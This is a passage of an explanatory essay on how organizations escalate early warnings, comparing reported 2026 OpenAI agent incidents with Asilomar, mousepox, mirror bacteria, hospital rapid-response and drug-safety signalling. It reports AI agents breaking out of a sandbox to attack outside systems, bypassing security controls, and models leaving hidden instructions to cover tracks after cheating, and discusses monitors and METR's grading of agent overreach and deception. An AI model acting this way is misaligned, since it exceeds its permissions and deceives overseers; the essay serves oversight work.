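Some of these warnings went no further because people put them in the wrong category. OpenAI filed the wiki posts under research, and Anthropic first described its incidents as operational failures. The June 27 alert may be another example, if responders took it for normal behavior in a hacking test. More evidence does not necessarily correct this mistake, because people put each new example in the same category. A person reporting an odd result can reduce the risk by describing what the model did before saying what kind of problem it is. For example, "An agent wrote to a system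 outside its sandbox" gives a security team a reason to act that "we found a new form of reward hacking" probably does not.

Other warnings went to the wrong recipients. Kelly sent his memo to seven people, each of whom could assume that another would deal with it. Hallman sent his question to a manager who did not realize it was urgent. At OpenAI, what the May team knew never reached the leaders of the July response, though others may have heard it. Sending a report to more people does not solve this, since it can make each of them feel less responsible. A sender does better to name one person, say what that person needs to decide, and ask for an answer by a certain date. If no answer comes, the sender knows that the warning has stalled, which Dunn apparently did not know.

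A warning can also reach a capable person who lacks the authority to act on it. OpenAI writes that its on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run, which leaves unclear who would have decided if they had advised stopping it. The company now plans a new escalation protocol that would specify who may pause or restart work after a misalignment incident. At Babcock & Wilcox, Dunn could analyze the danger but could not send instructions to power plants, and the department that could send them was waiting for another group's opinion.

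These failures can overlap, and fixing one may only expose the next. If the May team had called the security staff, the staff might still have seen the notes as a research curiosity, or recognized the danger but lacked the authority to stop a training run. A lab can find these gaps before an emergency by running a drill. The organizers give a researcher an invented transcript and time how long it takes to reach someone who understands what it shows and can pause the run.

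### When the warning arrives and work continues

Executives sometimes receive a warning and decide to carry on. Months before the agents' attacks became public, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no further security measures.

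In its reply to The New York Times, OpenAI did not address the emails specifically. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

The reporters saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place, but its connection to the breach is less certain. The published account does not give the emails' date or show whether they mentioned the message board. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release date cannot directly explain why its tests went ahead. But the same tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did release, and both models ran in the environment that nobody was watching closely enough.

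Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that OpenAI should replace its management. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in a Washington Post report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well, and that this explained the incidents at both. Speed is a plausible part of the explanation, because a delay matters more when there is a deadline, so people want more evidence before they stop a run. But speed does not explain why the July response team did not know something that colleagues had written down a week earlier.

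The emails differ from the other warnings because they were about the lack of monitoring itself and went to people who could fix it. Employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made most of the day-to-day security decisions. A clearer escalation route would not have changed the executives' answer. They would have needed a reason to put monitoring ahead of the release date, or someone above them who could insist on it.

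## When scientists took an early worry outside their laboratory

The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring emailed their own executives. University scientists have sometimes taken an early worry further, to rival laboratories, the government and the public. In the best-known case, a telephone call in June 1971 led within about three years to a worldwide pause in some genetic experiments, although nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

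### A telephone call about a tumor virus

In June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, attended a course on animal cells at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She described her project during a class discussion of safety. She planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. She would then put the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy the virus's genes for her to study.

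Mertz's instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and he feared that altered bacteria could spread cancer-causing genes. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz had worried about the misuse of genetic engineering but had not seriously considered this danger. Pollack telephoned Berg on June 28. The call did not take Berg completely by surprise because Mertz had already passed on some of the criticism (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

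Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about such experiments, but never sent it. They feared retaliation from their director, James Watson, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). It was safer for Pollack to criticize a professor on the other side of the country than to publish something his own boss might dislike.

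Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked others. Some scientists told him that nobody should cross certain lines in altering genes until they knew more. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Francis Crick, who had worked out DNA's structure with Watson, had no comment. By the end of 1971, Berg had postponed putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, the step that worried Pollack, and had called Pollack to tell him.

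Berg's group still made the combined DNA, and in 1972 Mertz helped find a much easier way to make it. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried her molecules in bacteria, she said she had destroyed the molecules because of the possible hazard.

### From one laboratory to a whole field

Berg asked Pollack to help organize a conference on the hazards of tumor viruses. About 100 scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no apparent change in their cancer rates. Berg also had his own staff tested. None of them was ill, but all had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already got out of the test tubes. These findings were reassuring about the virus, but they were little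 help in judging bacteria that carried its genes.

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid. Two researchers in the audience, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the problem. They also agreed to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

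Singer suggested that Berg lead the committee. By then scientists were writing to request plasmids, and some planned the same tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. On April 17, 1974, he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided to ask for a pause.

Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July and asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Scientists could continue to work with other animal DNA, but not "lightly." The 11 signers, who included Boyer, Cohen and Watson, acknowledged that they were relying on "judgments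 of potential rather than demonstrated risk." Like OPERA's physicists, they went public before they knew the answer, but they did so to ask for a delay rather than to announce a discovery.

Many scientists disagreed with the letter, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*.

### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 scientists returned to Asilomar on February 24, 1975, to decide how to resume the work. They had to rank the dangers of experiments that hardly anyone had done, and they had deferred the experiments most likely to provide the missing data. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the partial solution of using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained who might be liable if someone got hurt.

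The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement that allowed most experiments to resume, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. Berg called a vote just before lunch on the last day, and only four or five people opposed the statement. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen said he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

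### A prudent pause or a false alarm

By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and Berg and Singer accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. Pollack's warning was a false alarm by the definition used for AI labs.

Watson came to regret his part in the moratorium, which he called "a silly emotional response," according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). In *Dangers in the lab?*, an interview recorded in 2008 and 2009, he argued that nobody should regulate a risk without a quantitative estimate of it. He said the rules had held up research on cancer viruses for four years and other work for two. Berg had doubts too, telling a television interviewer in 1977 that he did not know whether he would do it again. A year later he drafted, but never published, a letter saying that more than 250 studies had caused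 no harm.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, called the caution prudent in his foreword to a later memoir by Fredrickson, a former NIH director. He thought Asilomar and the committee had delayed research by two or three years at most. Walters had a reason to defend the committee, but his estimate is close to Watson's. They disagreed mainly about whether a danger that nobody could measure justified any delay.

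Walters has the better argument, because scientists in 1974 had to decide without knowing how the experiments would turn out. Even a small chance of a serious epidemic could justify a short delay. Watson's rule would also put the fewest limits on the least studied experiments, because it places the burden of proof on the people who are worried. NASA placed the same burden on Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

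Watson's complaint is more convincing when applied to the rules that followed. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. Walters blames this delay partly on the lack of a clear revision procedure in the first guidelines. People who call for a pause can avoid this problem by deciding at the start what evidence would end the pause and who will collect it.

A researcher who stops voluntarily may also lose credit to a nearby colleague who continues. By delaying, Mertz gave up a good chance of being the first to clone a gene. While Berg's laboratory held back, Cohen and Boyer went ahead with bacterial genes, which seemed less dangerous, and received the patents. Yi writes that the suspension inadvertently gave them the opportunity.

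Other critics objected that the scientists discussed laboratory safety but left out the ethics of genetic engineering and most of the people it might affect. Some also doubted the evidence that later reassured the NIH. Grist quotes a critic named Wright as saying that researchers chose weakened bacteria for a safety test partly for political reasons, and that some of the animals still developed tumors. The two decades of experiments without known harm are much better evidence of safety than that one test.

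### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists had faced a larger fear in 1942 and answered it mainly by calculation. That summer Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and others met in Berkeley, California, to study whether an atomic bomb would work. Teller wondered whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release heat, which might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was at his vacation home in Michigan.

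Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely," as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how often such nuclei react, which weakened the argument. To allow for this, Teller and two colleagues assumed in a 1946 report that nuclei would react whenever they touched and that each reaction would release as much energy as possible. Even then, the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. They still wanted more research because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

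A written record of the calculation survives, but accounts of the 1942 conversations come mostly from memory. Compton described his talk with Oppenheimer years later in his book *Atomic Quest*. Physics Today reports that, in Compton's account, they concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he had settled the question by the time Oppenheimer returned. According to Nautilus, Bethe had said in 1982 that he never believed in the danger and would not have bothered to make the trip.

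Compton supposedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, but this most famous detail of the story is also the least certain. The figure comes from an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* dates to 1959. The interview is weak evidence that anyone set a numerical limit in 1942.

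### The mousepox result

Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra, Australia, had to explain why their animals had died. They wanted to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the mice infertile, and they were working with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice but not people. To strengthen the immune response, they added the mouse gene for interleukin-4, a protein that encourages the body to make antibodies.

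The altered virus killed mice from a strain that normally survives mousepox, as well as some mice that the team had recently vaccinated. New Scientist reported in January 2001 that the vaccine had protected only about half of the animals. The added protein had suppressed the immune cells that kill infected cells, and the mice needed those cells to fight off the virus.

The worry was that someone might use the same method to make smallpox deadlier or resistant to vaccines. The scientists consulted Australia's Department of Defence before submitting their paper, and the Journal of Virology published it in February 2001. Critics objected that the paper gave instructions to anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The team's defenders thought that governments needed the warning and that keeping one paper secret would not hide the idea for long.

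In *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001), two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, pointed out that earlier published work had already suggested what interleukin-4 would do. If so, secrecy would have kept little from a skilled attacker, which supported the defenders' case. But the team could also have discussed the danger before making the virus, when it could still decide not to. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review in advance, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective.

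### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some molecules of the opposite form, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few biologists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from these mirror-image molecules.

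In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked researchers to give up the goal of making mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The molecules of a mirror bacterium would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would take at least ten years to make one. They did not object to research on mirror molecules.

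Another of the scientists, Kevin Esvelt, had earlier faced a similar decision alone. He had discovered a way to spread an engineered gene through a wild population, and Pollack and Cobb report that he told nobody for a month, not even his supervisor. On mirror life, synthetic biologists worked with immunologists and ecologists, who could judge dangers the synthetic biologists might not have recognized.

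### Comparing the four worries

| | Evidence in hand | First person told | What scientists paused | What would have shown the worry mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1971 | SV40 caused tumors in hamsters; no data on altered bacteria | Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory | One step at Stanford, then two types of experiment worldwide | Animal tests showing that the altered bacteria could not survive or cause disease |
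| Igniting the air, 1942 | A possible mechanism; no measured reaction rates | Teller's colleagues at Berkeley, then Compton | Apparently nothing | A calculation showing that the fire would go out even under the worst assumptions |
| Mousepox, 2001 | Dead mice, including vaccinated ones | Probably colleagues in Canberra | No known experiments; the team took advice before publishing | For mice, a repeat in which they survived; for people, no safe test |
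| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Knowledge of how immune systems work; no mirror organism | No single person on record | The goal of making a living mirror cell | Proof that immune systems and natural predators could control one |

The strength of the evidence does not explain how much scientists paused. The mousepox team had the most direct evidence and apparently stopped the least, partly because it had already done the experiment. The mirror-life group had no organism to study and asked for the broadest restriction. This restriction was easier to accept because creating a mirror organism was at least a decade away, and few people would have to abandon work that was close to succeeding.

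The cases differ most in how safely anyone could test the worry. Bethe needed only a calculation. Immunologists can learn a good deal from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, before anyone makes a mirror cell. But to find out whether interleukin-4 makes smallpox deadlier, someone would have to make the virus that everyone feared. A researcher with an odd result from an AI model can also check whether the worry can be tested safely. If the worry is that the model would attack real websites, a team can test it on copies of those sites with no outside connection.

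### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The AI company OpenAI tried a public pause of its own in 2019. Its language model GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text it receives, wrote more convincingly than earlier ones. On February 14, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. The company released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse.

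Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping them from checking its work. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available, so withholding the full model longer would have achieved little.

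The fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated. Its text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and anyone can download far better models. But OpenAI was right that people would eventually misuse such models. Since 2024 it has published reports on people who used its products for scams and political propaganda, although it found that many of the propaganda campaigns attracted few readers. Researchers can therefore overestimate the danger of a current model while correctly predicting the risks of its successors. OpenAI's nine-month delay gave outsiders some time to study detection, but it did not prevent the later misuse.

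### What differs for a company

A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger remains if those rivals continue. Berg faced the same problem when other scientists asked for plasmids, but he could appeal to nearly everyone able to do the experiment. The government also paid for most of the research in the United States, so a scientist who broke the NIH's rules risked losing a grant. No single funder has that power over the leading AI companies. The companies' lawyers may also warn that an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break competition law.

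The biologists also faced commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on the new technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the safety rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. The moratorium lasted only a few months and came before most of the money, so it is weak evidence that AI companies would keep a similar promise for years.

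Secrecy makes even the first conversation harder at an AI lab. Mertz could describe an unfinished project to a class of visiting students, and Pollack could call her supervisor without asking permission. An AI researcher who discussed an unreleased model so openly would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

Molecular biology was also small enough that scientists could rely largely on personal contacts. Singer knew whom to recommend to the academy, and Berg could invite most of the key people to a single conference. AI researchers often have friends at rival companies, but thousands of people work on frontier models, and few of them can see what another company is training. Berg learned what other laboratories were planning because they had to ask him for materials. An AI company rarely needs to ask a rival for anything before starting a training run, so rivals don't learn about its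 plans that way.

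## Turning expert unease into written rules

The biologists at Asilomar wrote safety rules for experiments they could already describe. A lab that wants researchers to escalate early results has a harder job, because it needs rules for behavior nobody has seen yet. Hospitals and drug regulators can both act on a suspicion before anyone proves it. Many hospitals let one worried nurse summon an emergency team, while regulators combine thousands of reports that would mean little individually.

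### A nurse's worry as a reason to call

Patients on ordinary hospital wards sometimes get worse for hours before anyone steps in. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response system, which lets ward staff call a team with intensive care skills to a patient's bed. The rules for calling mostly use vital signs. In one Australian version, staff could call if a patient took fewer than five or more than 36 breaths a minute, had a pulse below 40 or above 140, or had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) below 90. They could also call out of "serious worry" about a patient whose readings were all normal. A nurse who did so did not have to convince anyone the worry was justified before the team came.

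Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that hospitals give nurses' worry different weight. In some, worry alone is enough to call the rapid response team, while in others it only adds to a score based on vital signs, so a nurse may not be able to call when the patient's readings are normal. This loses much of the benefit of counting worry, since nurses often worry before the readings change.

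Nurses often find it hard to say what worries them. Douw and colleagues found 170 descriptions of worry in 18 earlier studies. They merged synonyms into 37 signs and sorted these into ten indicators. Some indicators were physical, such as noisy breathing or cold, clammy skin. Others were agitation, a recovery not going as expected, and a patient's own feeling that something was wrong. The last was knowing without a rationale, which nurses described as a gut feeling or a sixth sense.

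The researchers turned the other nine indicators into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS), and asked about worry separately. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) tested the checklist on three surgical wards, where nurses filled it in every shift and whenever they felt worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 (2.9 percent) unexpectedly died or needed intensive or high-dependency care.

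The table gives the chance that a random patient from these 102 scored higher than a random patient from the rest. Guessing would give 0.50.

| What the prediction used | Chance of ranking the two patients correctly |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| DENWIS checklist | 0.85 |
| Vital signs alone | 0.86 |
| DENWIS and worry | 0.87 |
| DENWIS and vital signs | 0.91 |

The checklist did slightly better than the nurses' overall worry, which suggests that most of what they sensed could be written down. Adding worry to the checklist improved it a little, so the list probably still missed some of their knowledge. Combining the checklist with vital signs gave the best result, because nurses had noticed things the instruments did not measure.

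These figures may overstate how well nurses' worry predicts decline. Only five of the 102 patients died, and the other 97 counted because staff moved them to a unit that provides more care. A worried nurse may call a doctor, who then moves the patient, so worry can help cause the event it seems to predict. The researchers also appear to have built and tested the weighted score on the same patients, which usually makes a score look better than it is. But a separate study at the Mayo Clinic, *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), also found that worry predicted decline within 24 hours. Nurses there rated their worry on a five-point scale over 31,159 patient-shifts, and three reviewers evaluated the cases.

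*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year on three surgical wards, where nurses seldom called for help even when they were worried. Nurses recorded normal vital signs 18,727 times and were worried on 605 of those occasions. They called a doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. That high proportion may mean that the nurses called too rarely, rather than that their judgment was excellent. If a doctor's visit takes ten minutes and missing a patient's decline can be fatal, nurses should call even when they expect most visits to be unnecessary.

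### The MERIT trial

The largest trial of these emergency teams did not show that they save lives. Ken Hillman and colleagues published the trial, known as MERIT, in 2005, and Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) analyze it in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*. The researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals that had no such team to introduce one. Staff there had four months of lectures, videotapes and reminders, and carried the calling criteria on their ID badges.

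Over the next six months, staff in the 12 hospitals called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other 11. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. It occurred 5.31 times per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 times in the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64).

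Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was probably too small. Hillman's team planned it to detect a 30 percent reduction, but the outcome was rarer and varied more between hospitals than expected. Detecting that reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals, and the observed difference was only about 9 percent. The comparison hospitals may also have changed. Their staff could read about the new teams in medical journals, and their existing cardiac arrest teams may already have worked similarly. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined.

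Another explanation, which matters more for AI labs, is that staff often did not call the team when they should have. They called for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, even though the hospitals had clear numerical limits, months of training and a team ready to come.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) reanalyzed the trial's data and found that for each 10 percent increase in the proportion of calls that were early, hospitals had 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. But the analysis defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer arrests would have a higher proportion of early calls even if the calls prevented nothing. The analysis found no link between the proportion of early calls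 and the trial's main outcome.

MERIT tested the whole system, not the worry criterion by itself, so it shows neither that the criterion helps patients nor that hospitals should stop letting nurses call on a hunch. The best evidence for the criterion is that worry contains information that vital signs don't.

### Adding up weak suspicions

Each suspicion that drug regulators deal with is much weaker than a nurse's worry. A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug usually cannot tell whether the drug caused the illness. The thalidomide disaster showed what can happen when nobody collects such suspicions.

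In the late 1950s, doctors began giving thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative and for morning sickness. On December 16, 1961, The Lancet published *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, a short letter by William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. McBride wrote that about 1.5 percent of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had seen severe ones in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing.

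McBride gave percentages but not the number of babies, so the strength of his evidence is hard to judge. A figure of 20 percent could mean one malformed baby among five or three among 15. At the usual rate, chance alone would produce at least one among five babies about 7 percent of the time, but three or more among 15 only about once in 750 times.

Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, replied in a letter with the same title (Lenz, 1962) that he had seen 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug. According to Sydney University Press, he had already reported at a conference in Düsseldorf on November 18, 1961, that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with severely shortened limbs had taken it. The drug's German maker withdrew it later that month. By then there were thousands of affected babies in West Germany and none in East Germany.

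Governments responded by setting up permanent systems to collect suspicions. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964, accepts a report of a suspected side effect without proof that the drug caused it. Analysts then look for reactions that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

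Here a is the number of reports that link the new drug to the reaction in question, and b is the number that link it to any other reaction. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. This example uses invented figures:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 6 | b = 194 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the new drug's reports and 1 percent of the reports for other drugs, so the PRR is 3. The British researchers who developed the method treated a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 8, or about 6 with a common correction for small numbers, so someone should investigate the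 drug. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline on such statistics also covers the PRR's 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from about 1.4 to 6.6.

The cut-offs are conventions. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* found 41 published analyses with a clearly stated threshold, which used PRR cut-offs of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. When the British researchers applied their own conditions to 15 new drugs, they got 481 signals. About 70 percent were known side effects, 13 percent were probably due to the patients' underlying diseases, and the other 17 percent needed further investigation. The formula therefore gave experts a much shorter list to study but did not replace them.

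The PRR compares reports rather than patients, so it cannot show how dangerous a drug is. Publicity can also distort it. If a newspaper story about rashes prompted 400 more reports of rashes from the new drug, liver failure would make up six of 600 reports and its PRR would fall to 1, although the drug was as dangerous as before.

An AI lab could use the same arithmetic on its researchers' reports. Suppose 6 of its 40 reports of odd behavior by a new model concern attempts to get around a block, compared with 20 of 400 for older models. The PRR is again 3, and the result meets all three conditions. The lab would have to count logs with a common cause as a single report. Many complaints about goblins could also make a few about sandbox escapes harder to detect by shrinking their share of the total. Researchers would also have to file reports that seem too minor to escalate, so they would need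 a very short form and a place to send it.

### What OpenAI wrote after the breach

OpenAI began writing its own escalation rules after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's technical report on the incident says that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. OpenAI plans to add a protocol for misalignment to its incident response plan, with four parts:

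- **Triggers:** A list of behaviors that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls.
- **A route for reports:** A process for sorting and escalating misbehavior, whether an employee or a monitoring system noticed it.
- **Named teams:** A more specific account of which safety, security and other teams must take part.
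- **Decision rights:** A settled answer to who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI lists these under the heading "Changes made", but much of the wording describes work that is not finished. The company "is developing" the triggers and "will identify" the teams. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also set out to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that it told lawmakers it was working on an automatic kill switch.

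The most specific rule is OpenAI's rule for severe alerts. Automated monitors now read much of what the company's models write during training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so OpenAI's responders have to prove that an alert is harmless. Thiokol's engineers had the opposite burden of proving that Challenger was unsafe. The rule also spares responders from deciding under pressure whether a pause is worthwhile. If 10,000 chips cost $20,000 an hour, a four-hour pause costs $80,000. Even with only a 1 percent chance that the alert is real, the pause is worthwhile if missing the problem would do more than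 about $8 million of harm.

The new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. On June 27, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the run could continue, but they had not shown that the agents' behavior was harmless. Responders could make the same decision under the new rule if an alert counts as false once staff know its cause. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring them to show that the model did nothing it wasn't supposed to do.

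The 30-minute limit also applies only to alerts that page staff. A researcher who finds an odd transcript would need a similar promise, such as an answer by the end of the day. Otherwise, automated alerts would get a faster response than researchers' concerns.

### Telling the public

After the wiki incident became public in early September 2026, OpenAI promised a disclosure framework, which it published on September 16 as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers what the company tells the public and is separate from the technical report's protocol for how staff stop a problem.

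Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The reviewers put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organizations, take longer. Legal and security obligations can delay the details, but the company may issue an early notice. If the reviewers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can take the case to senior leadership.

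OpenAI says it favors disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident matters. This suits early results because a researcher can flag a behavior without first proving that it is dangerous. But the deadlines can help only after someone has noticed the behavior. OpenAI says the first six reports cover behavior it observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, the company took months to notice that incident.

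No other frontier lab appears to have published rules this detailed for escalating a model's odd behavior, though several have published related policies. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes OpenAI's policy as following similar steps by Anthropic. Whistleblower policies mainly cover wrongdoing by people at a company, and a strange transcript may not involve any. OpenAI's policy partly addresses this with a separate category for AI safety concerns. According to AIWI, its examples include unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

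### Grading severity by behavior

If rules use severity levels, people need a way to assign them. METR has published a method for doing this in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR grades each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stayed within its task. Higher tiers include getting around routine security or monitoring, and the highest involves resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. An AI model then ranks the cases within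 each tier, using how hard the same act would have been for a person to rank overreach, and how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably to rank deception.

These scales measure what the agent did rather than how much harm resulted, so they are more useful for early results than a legal definition based on 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model uploaded an image to a public website without asking the user. In another, models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. Neither seems to have done much damage, but the hidden instructions would score far higher for deception and are a better indication of what the models might do next.

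METR's collection is somewhat reassuring. In just five of the 44 cases, agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, and none effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But METR could include only incidents that someone had caught and described, so the collection would miss any agent that hid its actions successfully. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, so the collection cannot show how common each tier is.

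A researcher could grade the sandbox transcript in a few minutes. A model that spent an hour looking for a way around a block probably belongs in the tier for getting around routine security, and it would score low for deception if it openly reported what it had done. But the researcher would first have to notice that hour in the log and find it strange.

### When a formula beats an expert

The strongest case for written rules comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as which students would do well or which prisoners would offend again. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, expanded the comparison to 136 studies,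 covering medicine as well as psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in nearly half of the studies and roughly equal to the experts in about as many, while the experts were clearly more accurate in eight.

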